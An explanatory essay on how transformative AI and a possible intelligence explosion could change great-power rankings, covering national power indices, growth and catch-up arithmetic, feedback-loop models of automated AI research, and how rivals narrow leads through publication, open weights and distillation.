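# How transformative AI could change the ranking of great powers and the global balance of power

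## How national power is measured and projected

A great power is a state that can pursue its interests far outside its own region and compete with any other single state. Governments use rankings of these states by strength, and forecasts of how the rankings will look in ten or thirty years, to decide how many ships to build, which allies to court and which rival to worry about. The forecasts are based on population, economic output, military budgets and alliances, and they depend on these factors changing slowly, as they usually do. Some analysts think artificial intelligence (AI) could make these factors change quickly or matter less. Others expect AI to affect the ranking about as gradually as electricity or the computer did.

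No official list of great powers exists. The US National Defense University's *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2025) describes them as states that seek relative power against their largest rivals and dominance over smaller states. One of its chapters, *Evolving Strategies and Relationship Trajectories* (Lynch, Mankoff and Saunders, 2025), lists three: the United States, China and Russia. Russia's economy was the eighth largest in 2025, less than a tenth the size of the American one, so its place among the three comes from something other than output, above all its nuclear weapons.

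### Power as resources and power as outcomes

"Power" can mean what a state has, such as people, factories, money and weapons, or what it achieves with them, such as winning a war or deterring a rival. Rankings nearly always use resources, because they can be counted. *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (Greig and Enterline, 2017), the handbook to the best-known power index, defines power as "the ability of a nation to exercise and resist influence" and warns that material capabilities are associated with power but are not the same thing.

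Greater resources considerably improve a state's odds of winning a war, but they don't guarantee victory. The American Interest (2009) cites Ivan Arreguín-Toft's study of 196 wars over two centuries, in which the side with more soldiers and people won 71% of the time. When the weaker side turned to insurgency or guerrilla tactics against a conventional army, it won almost 64% of the time. Many of those wars set a large state against a much smaller one, so the outcome may follow resources more closely in a contest between two great powers with regular armies.

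Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, told Tufts Now (2026) that a country must convert its resources into usable forms of power and then sustain that power under stress. He doubts that China can do this as well as its size suggests, because it depends on imported oil, food and some advanced technology. But he also sees conversion as a major weakness of the United States, which has great latent strength but struggles to turn it into forces and equipment on the ground. *Measuring National Power*, an older study by the research institute RAND, raised a similar concern that intelligence agencies' counts of visible military hardware could give an incomplete and perhaps misleading picture.

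### The Composite Index of National Capability

The University of Denver's Korbel School names two measures as the most popular in quantitative research. One is plain economic size. The other is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which Singer, Bremer and Stuckey introduced in 1972 and which other scholars have kept up since. Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the current edition, covers every state from 1816 to 2022. To compute a score, one takes a state's share of the world total in each of six components and averages the six shares:

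CINC = (share of total population + share of urban population + share of iron and steel production + share of energy consumption + share of military personnel + share of military expenditure) ÷ 6

Rounded shares for 2022 illustrate how the sum works. They come from general statistics, not the project's own entries, so each may be off by a point or two.

| Component (approximate % of world total) | United States | China |
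|---|---|---|
| Total population | 4 | 18 |
| Urban population | 6 | 20 |
| Iron and steel production | 4 | 54 |
| Energy consumption | 16 | 26 |
| Military personnel | 7 | 10 |
| Military expenditure | 39 | 13 |
| Mean of the six | 12.7 | 23.5 |

On this index, China has nearly twice the capability of the United States. Steel alone accounts for more than a third of China's score, and military spending accounts for half of the US score.

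The index weights its indicators equally for convenience. Greig and Enterline concede that comparison rests on the "sometimes questionable assumption" that equal values of an indicator contribute equally to capability, so that a tonne of steel or a soldier counts the same in every country. They left out location because its effect depends on which two states are compared. They also left out political institutions and the competence of officials, which they think govern how well a state uses its capabilities. They say they were not trying to build the best predictor of success in diplomacy or war. Data errors can also distort the scores. The Correlates of War Project once found that Russia's military personnel for 2000 had been entered as 15.2 million instead of 1.004 million. Correcting the entry cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

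The choice of components matters more for AI than typing errors do. The index has no entry for chips, data centres or software. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined output of the specialised chips that train and run AI) at about 75% in May 2025, and the Chinese share at 15%. Replacing the steel figures with these shares raises the American score to 24.5 and lowers China's to 17, which moves the United States ahead of China. The swap is crude, and nobody knows whether computing power should get a sixth of the weight or a fiftieth. Still, the index includes steel for a reason. As CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *National Power After AI*, the Industrial Revolution made new resources and the industrial capacity to use them central to national power, and AI may have a similar effect.

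### GDP, and GDP multiplied by GDP per head

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year. Comparing two countries' GDP requires a common currency, and the conversion can use either market exchange rates or purchasing power parity (PPP). Market exchange rates show what a country's output would be worth abroad. PPP adjusts for price differences between countries, so it better reflects what a government can buy at home, such as the labour of soldiers and shipyard workers.

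Whether the United States or China has the larger economy depends on whether GDP is converted at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP). Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026*, a newspaper summary of International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections, puts American GDP in 2026 at $31.8 trillion at market rates and China's at about $20.7 trillion, or 65% of the American figure. At PPP, China leads by $11.7 trillion, according to Statistics Times (2026), which makes its economy about $43.5 trillion. Based on the world totals in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the United States has roughly 25% of world output at market rates and China 16%, while at PPP the shares are about 14% and 20%.

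Beckley thinks both CINC and GDP mislead because they are gross measures. Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, an article of 2018, proposed subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets to find its net resources. Much of what a populous country produces goes straight back into feeding, policing and caring for its own people, and only what is left over can serve abroad. Nobody has full accounts of that kind for two centuries of history, so he uses a stand-in, which The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces to a suggestion by the economic historian Paul Bairoch:

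Beckley score = GDP × GDP per head = GDP² ÷ population

In Beckley's measure, GDP stands for size and GDP per capita for efficiency. In round numbers, the United States has a GDP of $30 trillion and 340 million people, while China has a GDP of $20 trillion and 1.4 billion people. The Beckley ratio is the GDP ratio of 1.5 squared, or 2.25, multiplied by the population ratio of 4.1, which gives about 9 in favor of the United States. The 2026 figures above give 9.7. At PPP, China's economy is much larger than that of the United States, but the United States still leads on Beckley's measure by a factor of about 2.2.

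Three respectable measures thus put US strength at half of China's, one and a half times China's, or nearly ten times China's. Historical evidence gives Beckley's measure some support. *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers* (Beckley, 2025) reports that over two centuries, the states with more net resources prevailed in 70% of disputes, 80% of wars and every great-power rivalry. Beckley's standard example is nineteenth-century China, which looked powerful on paper but repeatedly lost to smaller, more efficient states.

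But squaring GDP and dividing by population, though a plausible way to compare two very large states, fails when one of them is a rich city. Singapore, with a GDP of about $0.66 trillion and some six million people, scores around six times as high as India, which has a GDP of $4.15 trillion and nearly one and a half billion people. Even between the United States and China, the formula probably overstates how much the poorer half of a population reduces a country's power. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026), part of an Australian think tank's power index, applies the "Beckley formula" to GDP forecasts at PPP for 2035 and gives the result 0.83% of the total weight, which seems fair given the limits of a single ratio.

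### How long-range projections work

A forecast of GDP for 2050 normally starts from the inputs to production. In the usual version, economists split growth into three parts:

growth of output = growth of productivity + 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labour

The weights are roughly the shares of national income that go to capital owners and workers, and they vary slightly by country and forecaster.

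Labour is the easiest part to forecast, since nearly everyone who will be working in twenty years has already been born. Beckley expects the American working-age population to grow by 3.7% over the next 25 years, or 0.15% a year, and China's to shrink by 24.5%, or 1.1% a year, a loss of about 240 million people. With a weight of 0.6, these changes add about 0.1 percentage points to annual American growth and subtract about 0.7 from China's, before accounting for technology. Later retirement or more women in paid work would reduce the drag on China's growth.

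Forecasters estimate a country's future capital stock by projecting investment and subtracting depreciation. The size of the stock can be misleading because countries differ in how much they produce with the same amount of capital. Beckley estimates that China now needs two to three times as much capital as the United States to produce each unit of output.

Forecasts of productivity are mostly guesswork. Forecasters commonly assume that a poorer country's productivity moves towards the leader's, quickly at first and then more slowly, because copying is easier than inventing. Beckley rejects the strong form of this idea, that poorer countries grow faster and so always overtake richer ones eventually. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of his earlier book, notes that his forecast of lasting American primacy depends on rejecting it.

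The last step, converting real output into dollars, can outweigh the other three. A country's dollar GDP rises when its prices rise or its currency strengthens against the dollar, even if it produces no more. China's real output grew faster than America's between 2020 and 2024, yet its dollar GDP fell from 70% to 64% of America's because Chinese prices stagnated while American prices jumped and the dollar strengthened.

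With a starting ratio and a growth gap one can work out a catch-up date. If the challenger's GDP is 65% of the leader's and grows two percentage points faster, then

years to parity = ln(1 ÷ 0.65) ÷ 0.02 = 0.431 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 21.5

Both numbers are close to the IMF's growth forecasts for 2026, which Newsquawk's *IMF World Economic Outlook* gives as 2.4% for the United States and 4.5% for China. Counting from 2026, China's economy would match that of the United States at market exchange rates around 2048.

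That date is very sensitive to the assumptions behind it. With a growth gap of one percentage point, the wait doubles to 43 years, and with three points it falls to 14. A lasting 10% rise in the yuan would bring the date forward by almost five years. The most important assumption is that the gap stays open for two decades. If it instead shrinks steadily from two points to zero over 20 years, as it might with an ageing workforce and slower copying, China's GDP would never rise above about 79% of America's. The choice of measure matters as much. On Beckley's score, with populations held fixed, China would need an economy twice the size of America's to draw level, which would take about 57 years at a two-point gap. An AI boom in only one of the two countries would change all of these estimates.

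Past projections give little reason for confidence in new ones. Beckley records that China's GDP rose from 12% to 41% of America's between 2000 and 2010. Extending that rate of increase would have predicted parity in about 2017. In 2021, CSET still thought it very likely that China's total economy would exceed America's for the foreseeable future, which is correct at purchasing power parity but has so far been wrong at market exchange rates.

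Even short-range forecasts of GDP rankings can be wrong. Statistics Times, using IMF data from October 2025, showed India about to pass Japan and become the fourth-largest economy. According to Springboard India's *World Economic Outlook, 2026*, the IMF's next full report, in April 2026, ranked India sixth, behind Japan and Britain. The same projections put it back in fourth place by 2027 and in third by 2031. India's GDP is within a few per cent of that of the countries ranked next to it, so a revision of the accounts or a move in the exchange rate can change its rank without the country becoming any stronger or weaker.

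### How alliances enter the count

CINC, GDP and Beckley's score each measure one state at a time and leave out alliances. The simplest way to include them is to add up the totals for each bloc. In 2025 the American economy was about 1.6 times the size of China's at market exchange rates. Germany, Japan, Britain, France and Italy together produced about $19.4 trillion, almost exactly as much as China. Adding them to the American side raises the ratio to about 2.6, and counting Russia with China then lowers it to about 2.3.

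Adding up allies' resources assumes that every ally would commit all of them. One can instead multiply each ally's resources by a guess at the share it would commit in a given crisis. If that share is one half, the American bloc has about 2.1 times China's resources. This result depends heavily on the guess, which would differ greatly between a war over Taiwan and an embargo on chips.

Some scholars look at what allies control rather than how much they produce. Beckley cites Stephen Brooks and Benjamin Vagle's finding that the United States and its allies take more than 80% of global revenue in research-intensive industries. He also reports that China could lose 14 to 21% of its GDP in a trade cutoff, compared with 4 to 7% for the United States. The United States has this advantage only as long as its allies join the cutoff.

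An article in *Foreign Affairs*, quoted in Dartmouth's *The Once and Future Superpower* (2016), counted the alliance network among the durable parts of American strength, "unless Washington unwisely decides to throw it away". Ten years later, it is uncertain whether Washington will keep it. Lynch and his co-authors follow American efforts to rebuild alliances between 2021 and 2024, but must then forecast to 2030 under the "America First" strategy that began in early 2025. Beckley writes of security guarantees turning into protection rackets. If he is right, counting allies at full value overstates American power.

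### The argument that no one is rising

Beckley's 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article is the clearest recent case for expecting the present order to last. He told Tufts Now that a rising power is one whose economy and military grow much faster than the world average and which is catching up with any states ahead of it. By that test, he argues, no country is now rising fast enough to overturn the global balance.

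His explanation is that rising powers in this sense have existed for only about 250 years. Before industrialisation, income per head grew by less than 2% a century, and a state gained mainly by exploiting or plundering others. Then productivity, population and military reach began to grow together, and the states that industrialised early pulled far ahead. The combined share of world manufacturing held by Britain, the United States and the German states rose from under a tenth in 1800 to more than half by 1900. Five new great powers appeared between 1850 and 1949, and only China has become one since.

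He says all three engines are now failing. Productivity growth in the advanced economies has fallen close to zero. Workforces are shrinking almost everywhere except in the United States and India, and India lacks skilled workers because nearly 90% of its young people lack basic literacy and numeracy. Conquest has become harder because cheap precision weapons help defenders. It is also less profitable, because most corporate wealth now consists of software, patents and brands, which armies cannot carry off. Demographic decline also rules out comebacks like Germany's after 1918 and the Soviet Union's after 1945.

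Beckley's statistics are weakest where they measure GDP in dollars. Much of the "reversal" he describes, including Japan's fall from 22% to 14% of American GDP, reflects exchange rates and inflation as well as real decline. At purchasing power parity (PPP), China's GDP is larger than America's and, according to Statistics Times, the gap is growing. Using dollars is defensible, since a state needs them to buy things abroad, but a substantial recovery in Chinese prices or the yuan would undo part of his trend without any change in the underlying economies. His demographic figures are much more reliable, and they support a forecast of slower Chinese growth whether GDP is measured in dollars or at PPP.

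He discusses AI briefly and sceptically. He notes that some forecasts show AI raising world output by 30% a year, while most economists expect it to add about one percentage point to annual growth. The worst labour shortages are in physical and social work such as nursing and cooking, and economies may need decades to reorganise around the new tools. In a McKinsey survey, about 80% of firms using generative AI said it had made no material difference to their profits.

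Beckley's conclusion that no country can rise depends on AI being a smaller change than steam and electricity. If the Industrial Revolution created rising powers by multiplying what each worker could produce, as his theory holds, then a second technology of that size ought to create them again, and might do so without a growing population. Beckley partly admits this near the end, where he writes that "forecasting is a perilous business" and adds that technology and politics often surprise.

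### AGI, superintelligence and the two routes to an upset

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The term describes consequences, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, uses a slightly wider wording, human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks, and calls the threshold unknown and potentially unknowable. AGI could easily arrive some time before a government stops arguing about whether it has.

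*Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Segal reports that many leaders of the top AI companies think it could come within three to five years if larger models and more computing power keep bringing predictable gains. He thinks ASI would transform geopolitics, but adds that its arrival is not guaranteed and that other researchers are more doubtful.

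The most extreme result would be a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and about half of the world's industrial output, but it still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. A state might therefore use AI to rank first in every index of national power and still be far from having a decisive strategic advantage.

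In a February 2025 paper, Mitre and Predd distinguished two ways AGI might upset the balance of power, and Mitre presented both to a Senate subcommittee the following month. One is a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a large advantage. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) gives the example of a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model equal to a million programmers, each as able as the top 1% of human programmers.

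The other is a systemic shift in the instruments of national power. In this case, the armed forces of the United States, its allies and its rivals all get access to AGI and adopt it at scale, which changes the terms of military competition. Mitre lists three areas of competition: hiding versus finding, precision versus mass, and centralised versus decentralised command.

The measures described above would barely register a wonder weapon. The owner's population, steel output and GDP would not change overnight, so a forecaster relying on them would have had no warning of the breakthrough. The weapon's value would also fall as rivals patched their systems or built their own, so the length of the lead matters a great deal. A systemic shift would be slower and would eventually show up in statistics, though perhaps in ones that nobody had thought to include. CSET compares it to industrialisation,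 which unfolded in waves over decades and was revolutionary because of how much it changed in the end.

A systemic shift can happen without any country being ahead in AI. For example, if cheap autonomous weapons made quantity matter more than quality, the shift would favor the country that could build the most of them. That country is currently China, and it would benefit even if all the important software ideas had come from the United States.

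## How one country could pull far ahead in AI

Armies and economies change little in a few months, so those who think an AI lead that short could upset the balance of power usually have in mind an *intelligence explosion*. In this scenario, AI systems do the research that improves AI, and progress accelerates rapidly as a result. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could build a better one still.

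### How a head start could grow

Suppose two countries follow the same path in AI and one is six months ahead. When the leading country's AI systems become able to do most AI research, its progress speeds up. The other country needs six more months to reach that point and continues at human speed until then, so it falls further behind.

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that whoever develops transformative AI first could overpower everyone else. The strongest version holds that once AI does AI research, any gap can only widen, so even a small lead becomes impossible to close. They quote an investor pitch in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

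The argument doesn't fully support the strong version. Suppose research in the leading country becomes ten times faster and stays at that speed. By the time a follower six months behind reaches the same point, the leader has made 60 months of progress at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too, so the gap stays at 60 months of old-pace progress. It keeps growing only if research keeps getting faster. If AI instead hits a ceiling, the gap closes. If that ceiling were 60 months of old-pace progress away, the leader would reach it after six months, when its advantage would peak, and the follower would catch up six months later. Copying or theft would close the gap sooner.

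### What a six-month lead contains

One common yardstick of AI capability is the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Amadori and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that this length was doubling every seven months up to early 2025. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the growth of recent years as exponential or perhaps faster. Suppose, then, that the length now doubles every four months. The leader's advantage in task length is

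advantage = 2^(speed-up × lead ÷ doubling time)

At the present pace, the length of the tasks AI systems can do doubles every four months, so a six-month lead amounts to a factor of 2^(6 ÷ 4), or about 2.8. If the follower's systems could do two-hour tasks, the leader's could do tasks of nearly six hours, which is useful but hardly decisive. If research runs ten times faster, six months would bring five years of progress at the old pace, which is 15 doublings, or a factor of about 33,000.

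| Speed of AI progress compared with today | Old-pace months in a six-month lead | Advantage if task length doubles every 4 months | Advantage if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 times | 18 | 23 | 6 |
| 4.8 times | 29 | 150 | 17 |
| 10 times | 60 | 33,000 | 380 |

The threefold row is closer to what Tom Davidson, one of the main modellers of the subject, expects. In March 2025 Davidson, who works at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, estimated that AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and possibly as much as ten years' worth, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

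The 4.8 comes from separating better algorithms from more computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the recent growth of computing power in the largest training runs at about 4.5 times a year, and the yearly gain from better training algorithms at about three times. AI researchers who work ten times faster speed up the algorithms, but they don't make chips arrive any sooner. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, total progress speeds up by

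(10 × ln 3 + ln 4.5) ÷ (ln 3 + ln 4.5) ≈ 4.8

This one correction cuts the leader's advantage from 33,000 to about 150.

These figures are not forecasts. They assume that the speed-up arrives all at once and lasts the whole six months, and that a trend produced by human researchers continues far beyond anything yet observed. The longest tasks in METR's set take a person 16 hours. Fifteen doublings would bring that to about 260 working years, and nobody has a test that long. Ord also thinks task length is a poor gauge of an intelligence explosion, because it behaves like the average time a machine runs between failures. Task length would become infinite if a system were perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, even if the system still could not learn on the job or think creatively. A 33,000-fold increase in task length therefore doesn't mean a 33,000-fold increase in ability,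 let alone power.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

AI could improve itself in several ways, which differ in speed and in which countries they favour. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more factories, along with the mines and transport that supply them.

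AI will probably automate software research before chip design or chip production, because software research is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff's work. Chip design depends more on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices, and chip production requires advanced robots. The feedback loops from automating each kind of work would probably add up, with the earlier ones still running when the later ones begin.

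| Loops at work | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Extra room for growth in effective compute | Countries most likely to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | 10^13 | United States |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to refit factories and print new chips | 75% | 10^6 | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
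| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years, to build factories | 90% | 10^5 | China and the Gulf states more than in the other cases |

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling it improves a model as much as using twice as many chips would. The odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They come from a companion piece, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which the same three researchers call a rough research note.

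The software loop accelerates if doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI, because the same chips can then run more than twice as many AI researchers and the next doubling comes sooner. Davidson and his co-authors cite an estimate that each doubling of effort yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In a standard growth model with a fixed stock of chips, a value of 1.2 means that each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before. At 3.6 it takes 39% less time, and at 0.4 it takes nearly three times as long, so progress soon slows sharply.

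The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. A six-month lead is long enough to train two generations of models in sequence, but it is only a fraction of the time it takes to build a chip factory. A short lead could therefore become a large one mainly through software, and Davidson and his colleagues put the odds of software progress accelerating at about even. If the acceleration depended on factories, rivals would have years to respond, and China's industrial base would matter more than a few months' advantage in algorithms.

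### A century in a decade, and a lead of months

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They note that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold. This is because each year models need roughly a tenth as much computing power to run at a given level of ability, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. AI now adds little to total research effort because it started from almost nothing. But if the trend continued until AI did as much research as all human scientists together, one more year of it would bring AI to 25 times as much.

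MacAskill and Moorhouse project that AI research effort could grow a hundred-billion-fold in a decade, even without a feedback loop in software and with growth in computing power slowing as it meets limits such as electricity supply. With the feedback loop, they project that it could grow ten-quadrillion-fold. Both figures assume that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of useful research, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call reasonable but open to disagreement.

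A greater weakness is that more research effort may not quickly produce finished technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Military technology involves both kinds of work. An AI system might find software flaws within hours, but a new submarine would still need sea trials.

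AI researchers as a group have been undecided about whether AI that did nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the median answer was a 41–60% chance that this argument was broadly correct, much the same as in 2016.

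*Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known claim about what such a speed-up would do for a country. He compares a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence to the coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and it destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. He also argues that a fast enough intelligence explosion might make even a few months' lead decisive, because AI could go from roughly human level to far above it in that time.

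Aschenbrenner's two claims require very different rates of technological progress. If technology advances at ten times the old pace, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade, a two-year lead equals 20 years of progress at the old pace, and the Gulf War comparison holds. A six-month lead equals only five. To fit 20 years of progress into six months, military technology would have to advance 40 times as fast as it does now. Aschenbrenner's claim about months therefore depends on the first superintelligent systems winning before anyone deploys them widely, for example by hacking and shutting down a rival's armed forces. Whether they could do so depends more on cyber war and nuclear deterrence than on the pace of AI research.

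### How explosive an explosion could be

In some models of self-improving AI, progress becomes infinite in a finite time. In the growth model above, with a value of 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if the first took four months, infinitely many would fit into about three years. Hardly anyone believes this would literally happen, but the result has encouraged the idea that an intelligence explosion would put the leader too far ahead to catch almost as soon as it began.

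Ord shows that the prediction of infinite progress depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into a year, so progress stays finite however much each generation improves. Progress could become infinite only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough. Ord thinks this is very unlikely, because feedback loops that take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it, improve a small part of the whole and soon run out of gains.

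He finds it plausible that progress would begin at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle at a much higher but steady rate of growth, and finally level off. A leader's advantage would grow fastest during the acceleration and shrink during the levelling off.

Ord's argument rules out the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion, but followers could still fall far behind. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring ten years of progress. Ord also warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

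### Chips and experiments as bottlenecks

More fundamentally, some doubt that AI research can speed up so much at all. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think coding agents may already show the early stages of an intelligence explosion, but they cite David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2025) as perhaps one of the strongest arguments against the idea. A common economic objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more researchers.

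Shortages of other inputs could also hold AI researchers back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Even a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. How far clever thinking can replace experiments is unknown. The paper cites only one attempt to measure this from company data and describes it as inconclusive.

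AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45%, so efficiency rises about 1.8-fold. Even if that process became free, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and his colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress jumps and then stalls until AI can improve the rest of the work.

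Algorithms and chips may also depend on each other. Cunningham's group cites research that finds algorithmic progress of about 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5 times at small scale. If the best new methods work only with enormous computing power, automated researchers could produce many ideas that nobody has enough chips to use.

Such bottlenecks would slow the leader without necessarily helping the follower. If chips limit progress, the country with more of them can run more experiments and apply more of its new ideas. The United States has several times China's computing power for AI, so it might pull far ahead even if it progresses more slowly than the explosion models suggest. But it has to keep building data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

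### How far AI research has become automatic

By 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of AI companies' own work. Cunningham and his co-authors collect the companies' figures. At Anthropic, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April, in a test of research choices, its Mythos Preview model made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

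These numbers measure activity and use better than they measure progress. More code does not mean proportionally more discoveries, and companies have an interest in describing their products as indispensable. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, a figure Cunningham and his colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. On benchmarks of AI research, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

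Cunningham's group uses the data to ask whether progress has become *self-sustaining*, meaning that AI alone could keep accelerating it with no growth in human staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the last quantity at 6.5. The middle quantity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus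 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The best available data suggest a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, each point has raised productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The same calculation with METR's survey figures gives only 2 to 4% per point. Cunningham and his colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. The gain from the latest few points could also be much larger than the average over all 16.

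Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumed return to research. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year once every kind of improvement is included. Using that figure instead of the threefold one, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% implied by Anthropic's own survey. OpenAI's 100-fold increase points to a higher threshold, because if research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is achieving less. With inputs this uncertain, the calculation can't show that self-sustaining acceleration is far off.

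In an August 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%.

Outsiders might not be able to tell when the threshold had been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same feedback and finds that a system can become self-amplifying before its progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can also be rapid without self-amplification. Ord says that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether an explosion is under way, and recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times. Without such data, a rival government would have to judge the leader's speed mainly from its released models, which might be months behind those it uses for research.

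## How fast rivals catch up

According to the research group Epoch AI, American companies have built every model at the frontier of AI since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Chinese companies have stayed that close with far less computing power, or *compute*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), combined. Chinese companies can stay close with less compute partly because a follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's work.

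### How a lead shrinks

Rivals can learn some methods from published research and work out others from the finished product. Just hearing that something works helps them a great deal, because they then know where to put their effort. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several other companies had their own within months.

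The leader can publish less, but selling a product still reveals that it works. Secrecy also cuts the leader off from outside criticism. The leader can learn from others too. Epoch AI notes that the big American companies still follow the academic literature and can copy Chinese methods, especially from open models. Even a company that understood the leader's new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time.

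A leader can also give its models away by releasing their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download these *open-weight* models. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) says that the open models people discussed used to be almost always Meta's Llamas, but that over the past year they have all come from China. The most capable American models are closed, so China now gains little this way. Countries that have some chips but no leading AI company benefit most. American companies lose customers by staying closed. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, who thinks cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

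A rival can copy some of a closed model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the replies, a practice the industry loosely calls *distillation*. One actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the output of its Claude models. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) from Claude, although about four billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model.

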